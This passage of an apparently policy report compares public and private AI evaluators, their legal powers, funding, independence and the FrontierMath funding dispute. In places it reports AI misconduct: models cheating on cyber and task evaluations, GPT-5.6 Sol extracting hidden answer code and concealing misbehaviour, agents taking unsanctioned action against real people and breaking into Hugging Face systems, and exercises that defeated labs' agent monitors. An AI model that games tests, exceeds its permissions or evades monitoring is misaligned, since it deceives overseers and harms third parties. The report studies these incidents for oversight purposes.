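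Some of these findings were awkward for the institute itself. It found that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which casts doubt on how well those tests measure ability. It also disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations during a routine test. It then described its new security measures and analyzed why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved that way.

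An evaluator that causes such an incident has failed at part of its job. But the institute published what happened, which gave its critics material to use against it and everyone else a way to judge its work. Other researchers can learn from the report, and a minority party in Parliament can question ministers about it. An outside inquiry would have been more convincing, because the institute investigated itself.

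The institute also has close ties to senior levels of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer since 2024, advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and its findings inform regulation, according to Transformer, which considers it more influential within its government than the American center is in Washington.

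As further evidence, Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable mention several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found. The comparison is suggestive, but the center may have privately reported weaknesses that the companies did not credit to it. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the center.

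UK AISI's good relations with developers carry a risk of capture. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has studied with Anthropic how attackers could corrupt the data that models learn from. Its staff gain knowledge from these projects that they could not get elsewhere, but they also form friendships and shared goals with the people whose products they judge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public overview of two years of testing, is meant to give governments, companies and the public a shared understanding of AI. Readers have to trust that the institute did not soften its findings to protect its partnerships. The GPT-6 Astra result suggests that it is at least sometimes willing to embarrass a partner.

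### The European AI Office and its scientific panel

The European AI Office is a regulator as well as an evaluator. It belongs to the European Commission, the European Union's executive, and its first head, Lucilla Sioli, came from the Commission's staff. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act of 2024 that cover "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model.

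The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to the model is enough to incur a fine.

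The scientific panel is the closest to an advisory body in this report's sense. The Commission sought 60 independent experts for it in 2025. The Commission selects the members, but the Act requires them to be independent of AI developers, take instructions from no one and declare their interests publicly. The panel advises the AI Office on matters such as how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks.

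Article 90 also lets the panel raise a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete Union-wide risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. After informing a board of member state representatives, the Commission may use its powers to investigate.

Suppose a company releases a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold in the Act. University researchers discover that it can plan attacks on hospital networks, and the panel sends the Commission an alert with the researchers' results. The Commission could then ask the company for its internal test results, evaluate the model, and designate it as having systemic risk even though it is below the threshold. The company would then have to meet the strictest duties.

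The alert gives outside scientists a formal way to raise a concern that the Commission has overlooked, which neither CAISI nor the British institute offers. But under Article 90 the Commission "may" act on an alert and does not have to, and nobody is required to publish it. A Commission that wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington over an American company could study the matter for months without the public knowing. The alert would still leave a written record that the Commission had been warned, which could matter if something went wrong later.

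The Commission also combines several roles. It chooses the scientists, tests the models, decides whether a company has broken the law and sets the fine. The Federation of American Scientists criticized the NSA's director for a smaller combination of powers. But companies can challenge the Commission's fines before the EU's Court of Justice, and the main rules are public.

### Access by consent and access by law

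| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None in statute | None in statute | The AI Act and a Commission decision |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Answers to | NIST and the commerce secretary, and informally a White House office | The technology secretary | The Commission's leadership |
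| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines for refusal |
| Publication | Halted in June 2026, with exceptions | Frequent, including critical findings on American models | Not required for its evaluations |
| Leadership | Two directors left in 2026, and an acting head remains | New director in 2025, same technology chief since 2024 | First head came from the Commission's staff |

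Voluntary access can be quite deep. For the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes tested American models without the safeguards that developers keep on in the public versions, to measure the models' full capabilities. A developer is more likely to offer such access, and to explain its system frankly, if the evaluator cannot fine it over the results.

A developer that expects a bad result has the least reason to cooperate, and only the European evaluator can compel it to. Guston's theory of boundary organizations suggests that voluntary cooperation has worked so far because developers get free testing and a more believable safety document in return. That arrangement could break down as soon as one harsh report hurts a company more than all the earlier ones helped it.

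Compulsory access also has drawbacks. A company that knows any test may be used as evidence against it could have its lawyers answer the evaluator's questions, or delay a European launch. Nobody can yet weigh these effects against the benefits, because the Commission has had its full powers for only four months. The strongest design may be one in which developers cooperate willingly because the law could otherwise force them to, but neither CAISI nor the British institute can rely on such a law.

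### Secret results and secret rules

The British record suggests that an evaluator can publish much about dangerous abilities without showing attackers how to use them. The institute's report on Mythos Preview gave success rates and numbers of completed steps, which would be of little use to a criminal. The American government kept quiet about the same family of models. Outsiders cannot check whether its testers found something more sensitive, but even if they did, a blanket halt would be a blunt way to protect it.

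Secrecy does more damage when it covers an evaluator's rules than when it covers only its results. A legislator who cannot see a classified result can still accept it if the tests, the threshold and the people applying them are open to criticism. If the rules are secret too, the legislator can only trust the officials, and those officials are the ones the administration's opponents trust least. In Cash and colleagues' terms, secret results mostly reduce an evaluator's credibility with outside scientists, while secret rules reduce its legitimacy with everyone who had no part in setting them.

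### Closeness to the executive

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The evidence is thin because it comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, but it fits the year's other events.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Bimber's theory of neutrality supports this fear, because the center would come to depend on a single principal. An informal arrangement is also harder for Congress to supervise than a formal one, because no document specifies who can give instructions or about what.

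Others argue that the center could gain prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because the center had little influence when it was distant from the White House. In June the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the center had apparently tested the model days earlier and that officials had briefed Fall on its capabilities, yet the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. The decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Independence does not make an evaluator relevant if its findings never reach the people making such decisions.

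By November, however, only the drawbacks of closer ties were visible. The center's appropriation had not grown, its director's post was vacant, and it was not publishing reports on leading American models. The White House pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a study of AI risks by his science advisers. Closer ties might still bring money in a later budget, but a well-funded evaluator that cannot publish would serve only one of its audiences.

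Britain shows that closeness to government does not have to end this way. Its institute answers to a minister, shares a senior official with the prime minister's office and has a former intelligence official as director, yet it publishes critical findings month after month. The difference may be that British ministers have let it publish, a practice that a new minister could end.

The British institute can criticize companies more easily partly because most of those it criticizes are American, so a harsh report seldom hurts a British employer or a donor to a British party. American officials have to weigh each finding against the interests of some of their country's largest companies. A damaging report on a British product that ministers had just praised would be a fairer test of the British arrangement.

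Differences in budget also complicate the comparison. The British institute may be more influential because it can afford better staff and more tests, in which case CAISI would improve with $80 million a year even if its reporting line stayed the same. Or ministers may have given the institute the money because they already trusted it. Comparing the three evaluators cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ in budget, law, political system and closeness to the companies. Outsiders also cannot count the problems that CAISI has quietly persuaded a developer to fix.

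Future events could make the American case more informative. If CAISI's budget grows while its reports on American models stay secret, its closeness will have brought it resources but lost it public trust. The critics will have been too pessimistic if it publishes an unwelcome finding about a company that the White House favors and its leaders keep their jobs.

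## International scientific panels on AI

A government has little reason to trust another country's tests of that country's own AI companies. An international scientific panel can at least give governments that distrust one another a shared description of the evidence to argue from. Its members review existing research, including the results of national evaluators, rather than run their own tests. They report what scientists know, how sure they are and where they disagree.

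Two international scientific panels cover AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a British summit in 2023, and the other belongs to the United Nations. The usual model for both is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### The climate panel as a model

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Governments and accredited organizations nominate authors for each report, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. The authors send a first draft to other experts and a second draft to experts and governments, and must answer the comments in writing. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew about 78,000 comments.

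The scientists remain responsible for the long chapters, but governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. Governments decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The scientists attend the approval meeting and can reject any wording that their chapters do not support.

Few of the IPCC's early authors came from developing countries, which strained the panel's relations with those countries. In response, the panel has since paid for their scientists' travel and given each working group two chairs, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one. Most climate research still comes from richer countries, but people from poorer countries now take part and can question how the panel's authors use it.

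A full cycle of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He says the reports withstand scientific scrutiny because of the long reviews, but notes that government approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

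AI changes too fast for such a schedule. The first report of the UN panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years and roughly triple in one, so an annual report is also out of date before the next one appears.

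### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the science of advanced AI. Britain commissioned the report and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because a year was too long to wait between editions, Bengio's team also published two short updates in 2025, on capabilities in October and on safeguards in November.

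More than 30 people wrote the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, nearly all of them at organizations in North America or Europe. Governments take part through an advisory panel. The 30 countries invited to the summit, the European Union, the OECD and the UN could each nominate one member. The British government's list of advisers includes Canada's chief science advisor and a professor from São Paulo. According to the list, the nominees are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries.

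The nominees offer technical feedback but do not approve the report. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society groups also reviewed the second edition. Bengio and colleagues write that they adopted comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content. They also state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A government can therefore support the report without agreeing with any of it, which makes it easy for governments to join but also to ignore the findings.

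The International AI Safety Report leaves some disputes open. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans could lose control of AI systems, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which show more precisely how much the possible outcomes differ.

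All 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed, while China and the other 28 stayed. The withdrawal hurt the report's standing with the government that matters most to the leading AI companies. But it could not delay the report or change its text, whereas under the climate panel's rules a hostile government could have stayed and contested every line of the summary.

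The report's British origins are another weakness. The British government owns the copyright, and the AI Security Institute, whose tests are part of the evidence on AI, supplies much of the secretariat. There is no sign that ministers altered the text, but officials in Beijing or Washington have to take the writers' word for that.

The second edition also covers less. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition is limited to risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. India's technology minister wrote in a foreword that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion" and depends on fair access to data and computing power. The narrower report is probably less relevant than the first to governments with those priorities.

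### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel on August 26, 2025, without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and can add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need.

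Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say over its administration and more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A country with few AI scientists may see its government as its only way into the process, whereas a country with many can expect its scientists to be chosen anyway. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the resolution leaves out how the panel should draft its reports or settle disagreements.

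Secretary-General António Guterres picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

When the Assembly considered the list in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organization not to "regulate or stifle" strategic technologies. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about how governments might later use its findings.

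The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 countries did not record a vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing ties to a leading state-owned bank. The European Union, Canada, Australia and South Korea were among those that welcomed the panel.

The US objection matters more than the count suggests. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Cash and colleagues' idea of a minimum for each audience applies here, because 117 supporters cannot make the panel legitimate to the government that hosts most of the companies. Two Americans still serve on the panel, since members do not represent their governments.

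### What the UN panel has published

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. Some of its examples would not fit in a report on frontier risks, such as machine translation errors in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. "Smallpox" became "syphilis", and a patient was told that the intravenous antibiotics they had received were insecticides.

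The members also said they could not tell whether AI's gains on single tasks would add up to growth across an economy, or how much AI had raised the risk of a deliberate pandemic. They left out military uses because the resolution excludes them. The exclusion probably made the panel easier to create, but it prevents the panel from addressing one of the subjects on which rival governments distrust one another most.

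The first thematic brief followed on September 21. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, its summary of the brief, the panel blames the break-ins on neglect of basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

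A second brief, on how countries can build their own expertise, appeared in November. China had asked in February for the subject to be a "core issue". The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* from UNIN, a network of UN staff, explains that the panel found that countries do not have to develop frontier models to benefit from AI, and that tests written with native speakers can show whether a system works in their languages. The two briefs served different audiences, and if the panel had published only the first, it might have looked like a project of rich countries.

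### How the two AI panels compare

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau that governments elect | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who controls the text | Scientists write it, and governments approve the summary | The writers | The 40 members |
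| Speed | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year, with two updates in 2025 | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Poorer countries | Share the chairs of working groups | Some nominate advisers | Share the chair and hold many of the seats |
| Companies | Can supply authors and reviewers | Review drafts | Four members work for large US technology companies |

Poorer countries have a much stronger position on the UN panel than in the Safety Report. Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries and help to write its text, while Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda can only comment on the Safety Report through their nominees. But a scientist's nationality does not reliably predict whose concerns they will raise, since some members from poorer countries work at universities in richer ones.

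Oweke notes that governments on all sides wanted to protect the UN panel from the technology industry, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. These members know things that outsiders do not, and they are too few to decide the text alone. But unlike the Safety Report's company reviewers, they belong to the drafting group and can object from inside it to a sentence about their employers.

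The panel's funding raises further doubts. The resolution provides staff support for the panel from "existing resources" and invites donations, which the UN must make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the first report. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance the AI companies it assesses. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Publishing them would be a simple way to answer such reports.

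The two panels also share people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. A government that thinks Bengio exaggerates the dangers of AI has no other international panel to turn to.

Neither panel can make a company hand over its models or records. In February, the Safety Report found that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's tests had put the length of such tasks at just over three hours.

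### Consensus or recorded disagreement

The oldest complaint about scientific panels is that their wording gets weaker because everyone has to accept it. In Madrid in 1995, IPCC scientists proposed saying that the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Oil-exporting countries resisted, and the meeting settled on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments reviewing a report's summary removed figures that grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were growing. The figures stayed in the full report, but few ministers read full reports.

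Scientists can weaken a text without government involvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the UN panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", because it leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio thinks the panel made a political choice by trying to sound neutral. The criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole report, which elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges.

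Suppose 40 scientists estimate the chance of a serious loss of control over AI by 2035. Twenty say 1%, 12 say 10% and eight say 40%. They could all sign a statement that the risk "cannot be excluded", but a minister would learn almost nothing from it. The average, 11.5%, is more informative but doesn't show the split. A minister would learn most from the three estimates and the reasons for them, especially if the eight had seen evidence that the others had not. However, a government that prefers to do nothing could quote the 20 and ignore the rest.

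The IPCC partly avoids this choice by giving fixed meanings to the words it uses for probability. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. It also rates how much evidence supports a finding and how far experts agree on it. This approach works better for temperatures, where scientists have long records and tested models, than for AI systems that do not exist yet.

Defenders of government approval reply that it commits governments to the text politically, though not legally. A delegation that has accepted a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as foreign propaganda at the next negotiation. The wording of the climate findings also became stronger over time, even though governments had to approve it. In 2021 they accepted a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal", 26 years after they had negotiated the word "discernible".

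Approving a report's summary binds governments only loosely, however. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the same report.

Both AI panels have chosen speed and candor over this kind of commitment. The UN panel's members affirm only a "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point. The panel's warnings have been fairly blunt. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned in the panel's July press release that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel came close to this in its agreed text, where it warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes" and found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It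 went further in a September thematic brief, writing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It published that brief in an unedited version, and Oweke points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

At the July launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), but a government that never approved the text can still say it didn't agree to it. The UN has left political agreement to a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. At the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, the Dialogue's co-chairs are supposed to negotiate "common understandings" among governments on what to prioritize. Governments could then commit to a political text while the scientists kept control of their own. During the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide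 whether the panel continues.

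## Private AI evaluators: funding, access and independence

International panels can only review tests that others have run, and private organizations run many of them. METR, a nonprofit, mainly measures what AI agents can do on their own. Apollo Research tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, tracks AI's progress and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. American law gives none of them a right to see an unreleased model, so each must agree on terms with the company it will judge.

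### How an evaluation is arranged

The terms of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are unusually well documented. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to the software that runs the model as an agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication.

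METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol went badly because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. If METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40. If it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. If it left those attempts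 out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400.

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research therefore depended on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

Terms vary by project. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, METR sent participants a draft a week before publication and told them it was not asking for approval. It also offered them a "silent exit", which let a company withdraw without public notice. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced this design. A silent exit can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. If five companies join and the one with the worst results leaves, readers see four decent records and may conclude that the industry is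 doing well.

Anthropic has let METR read unredacted drafts of its risk reports and publish reviews of them. In one report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR did not conclude that the risk was high, but it publicly criticized the argument of a company whose cooperation it needs.

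Other evaluations never become public. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that nondisclosure agreements often prevent the organization from discussing its tests of unreleased models, though it refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on released models. The lack of a bad report about a new model is therefore weak evidence that nobody found a problem.

Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to information about its funding and relationships with AI labs as well as about models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to see some of the relationships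 they need to know about to judge METR's independence.

### Who pays the evaluators

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Nonprofit |
| Money from AI companies | None, but free use of their models | Market-rate fees for evaluations | Fees for benchmarks, tests and reports |
| Other money | Donors, Britain's AI Security Institute and a European AI Office contract | Investors and some philanthropy | Mostly one large donor |
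| Main safeguard | Bars donations from employees of leading AI companies | No fee that depends on the result | Editorial control over what it publishes |

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from lab employees. It still accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the labs' models, and does not put a value on them. Their value may be considerable, since Epoch received a $600,000 grant for computing alone in July 2026.

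Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as auditors do in established industries. Its rules, published in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), bar it from accepting payment that depends on the outcome, other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and work that would misrepresent its research. They also bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

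These rules do not address the hope of being hired again. Apollo also has a newer interest, because it took outside investment in 2026 to build tools that monitor AI agents. Its customers may include the companies it evaluates, and alarming findings about AI agents could increase demand for its product. Apollo Research (2026) describes one protection, "mission seats" on the board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the company's mission first. Such directors hold one of the three seats now and would hold two of six if the board expands, so they can argue against the other directors but not outvote them.

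Epoch AI is funded by both donations and contracts. Its *Funders* page lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for investment firms and government bodies. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidize its clients. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that it will then have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes financial sense, but it gives Epoch a financial stake in the AI progress it measures.

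### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models could solve no more than 2% of them. Contributors signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and many believed that only Epoch would have them. Secrecy mattered because a model trained on the answers can score highly without being good at mathematics.

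Epoch had not announced that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark, and its contract barred it from doing so without OpenAI's permission. On December 20, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that Epoch added a line to its research paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not say in that line who owned the problems or who could see them.

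In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that even contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on them, but only verbally.

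Besiroglu also mentioned a "holdout" set that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch verify results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing this set. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not yet vouch for it.

Epoch AI then published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but could not share them without OpenAI's written permission. For a final set of 50, OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch also conceded that its contract had never stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians, without naming OpenAI, that an AI company was the sponsor.

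In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the holdout set an illusion because, if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could pay others to solve them too. He also pointed out that no other developer would see any of the questions in advance, and predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently.

Several people on LessWrong raised a different objection, that a promise not to train on the problems would still let OpenAI test many small experimental models on them and keep the methods that scored best. Some contributors had probably believed they were helping to warn the world about dangerous progress, and now worried that they had helped to speed it up. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

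Epoch published its own test of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the set of problems had since changed. OpenAI may also have given the model more computing time. Because of such differences, a developer's score and an outsider's score for the "same" model can differ by a factor of two or more, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated.

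A better check for cheating compares problems whose solutions OpenAI has with problems whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports such a comparison for a later model. In the main set, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of these and 42% of the other 53. A rough 95% range for the difference is about −5 to +25 points, so the result is consistent with either no advantage or a substantial one. In a smaller set of harder problems, the model solved 55% of the 20 that OpenAI did not have and 25% of the 28 that it did. OpenAI had seen neither the questions nor the solutions for these 20, so Romer's objection does not apply to them, but they are too few to settle the matter.

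Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. Its benchmark pages now carry a standing notice about OpenAI. *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, which is owned solely by Epoch. Any organization can buy the programs that check the answers, though OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. Competitors now get the same terms as OpenAI, but Epoch still has a financial relationship with OpenAI.

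In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the original problems because of errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outside mathematicians might have found the errors earlier if the problems had been public, although developers could then have trained on the problems.

### Limits and close relationships

Evaluators have often had little time to test models. When METR tested o3 in April 2025, it reported that the testing time was relatively short, that it had used only simple agent software, and that the model could probably do better with more effort. Understating a model's ability is a serious error in a test meant to detect danger.

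Some access has since become much deeper. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, someone from METR worked with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. These were in the companies' internal systems, so an outsider with only remote access to a model could not have found them.

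METR's main conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why such access is useful. The model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehavior, but METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Apollo found the model far less likely than its predecessor to write that it knew it was being tested. The model may have become worse at recognizing tests, or it may recognize them without writing it down. METR warned that future models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade detection, and that nobody can rule this out by testing a model from outside before release.

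Close cooperation with developers also creates conflicts of interest. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which reported that a training method had reduced covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. Apollo could not have done this work without OpenAI. But it now evaluates models from a developer whose safety training it helped study, and it would have to criticize its own research if the method turned out to work badly.

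People also move between evaluators and developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Daniel Kokotajlo, Apollo's first mission director, left OpenAI in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to help found Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work and makes training environments for AI agents. Former employees may be loyal or hostile to their old employer, and current evaluators may hope for a job at a company that pays far more than a nonprofit.

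### When the audited choose and pay the auditor

Other industries offer stronger evidence than AI does. In Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, the law required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and technicians repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

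Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard under the new system. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

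The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it does not show which change had the most effect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) offers some evidence on this from nearly 17,000 factory inspections for violations of labor standards. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the inspection than when its customer did, and also when they had inspected the same factory before. Factories that pay for their own inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

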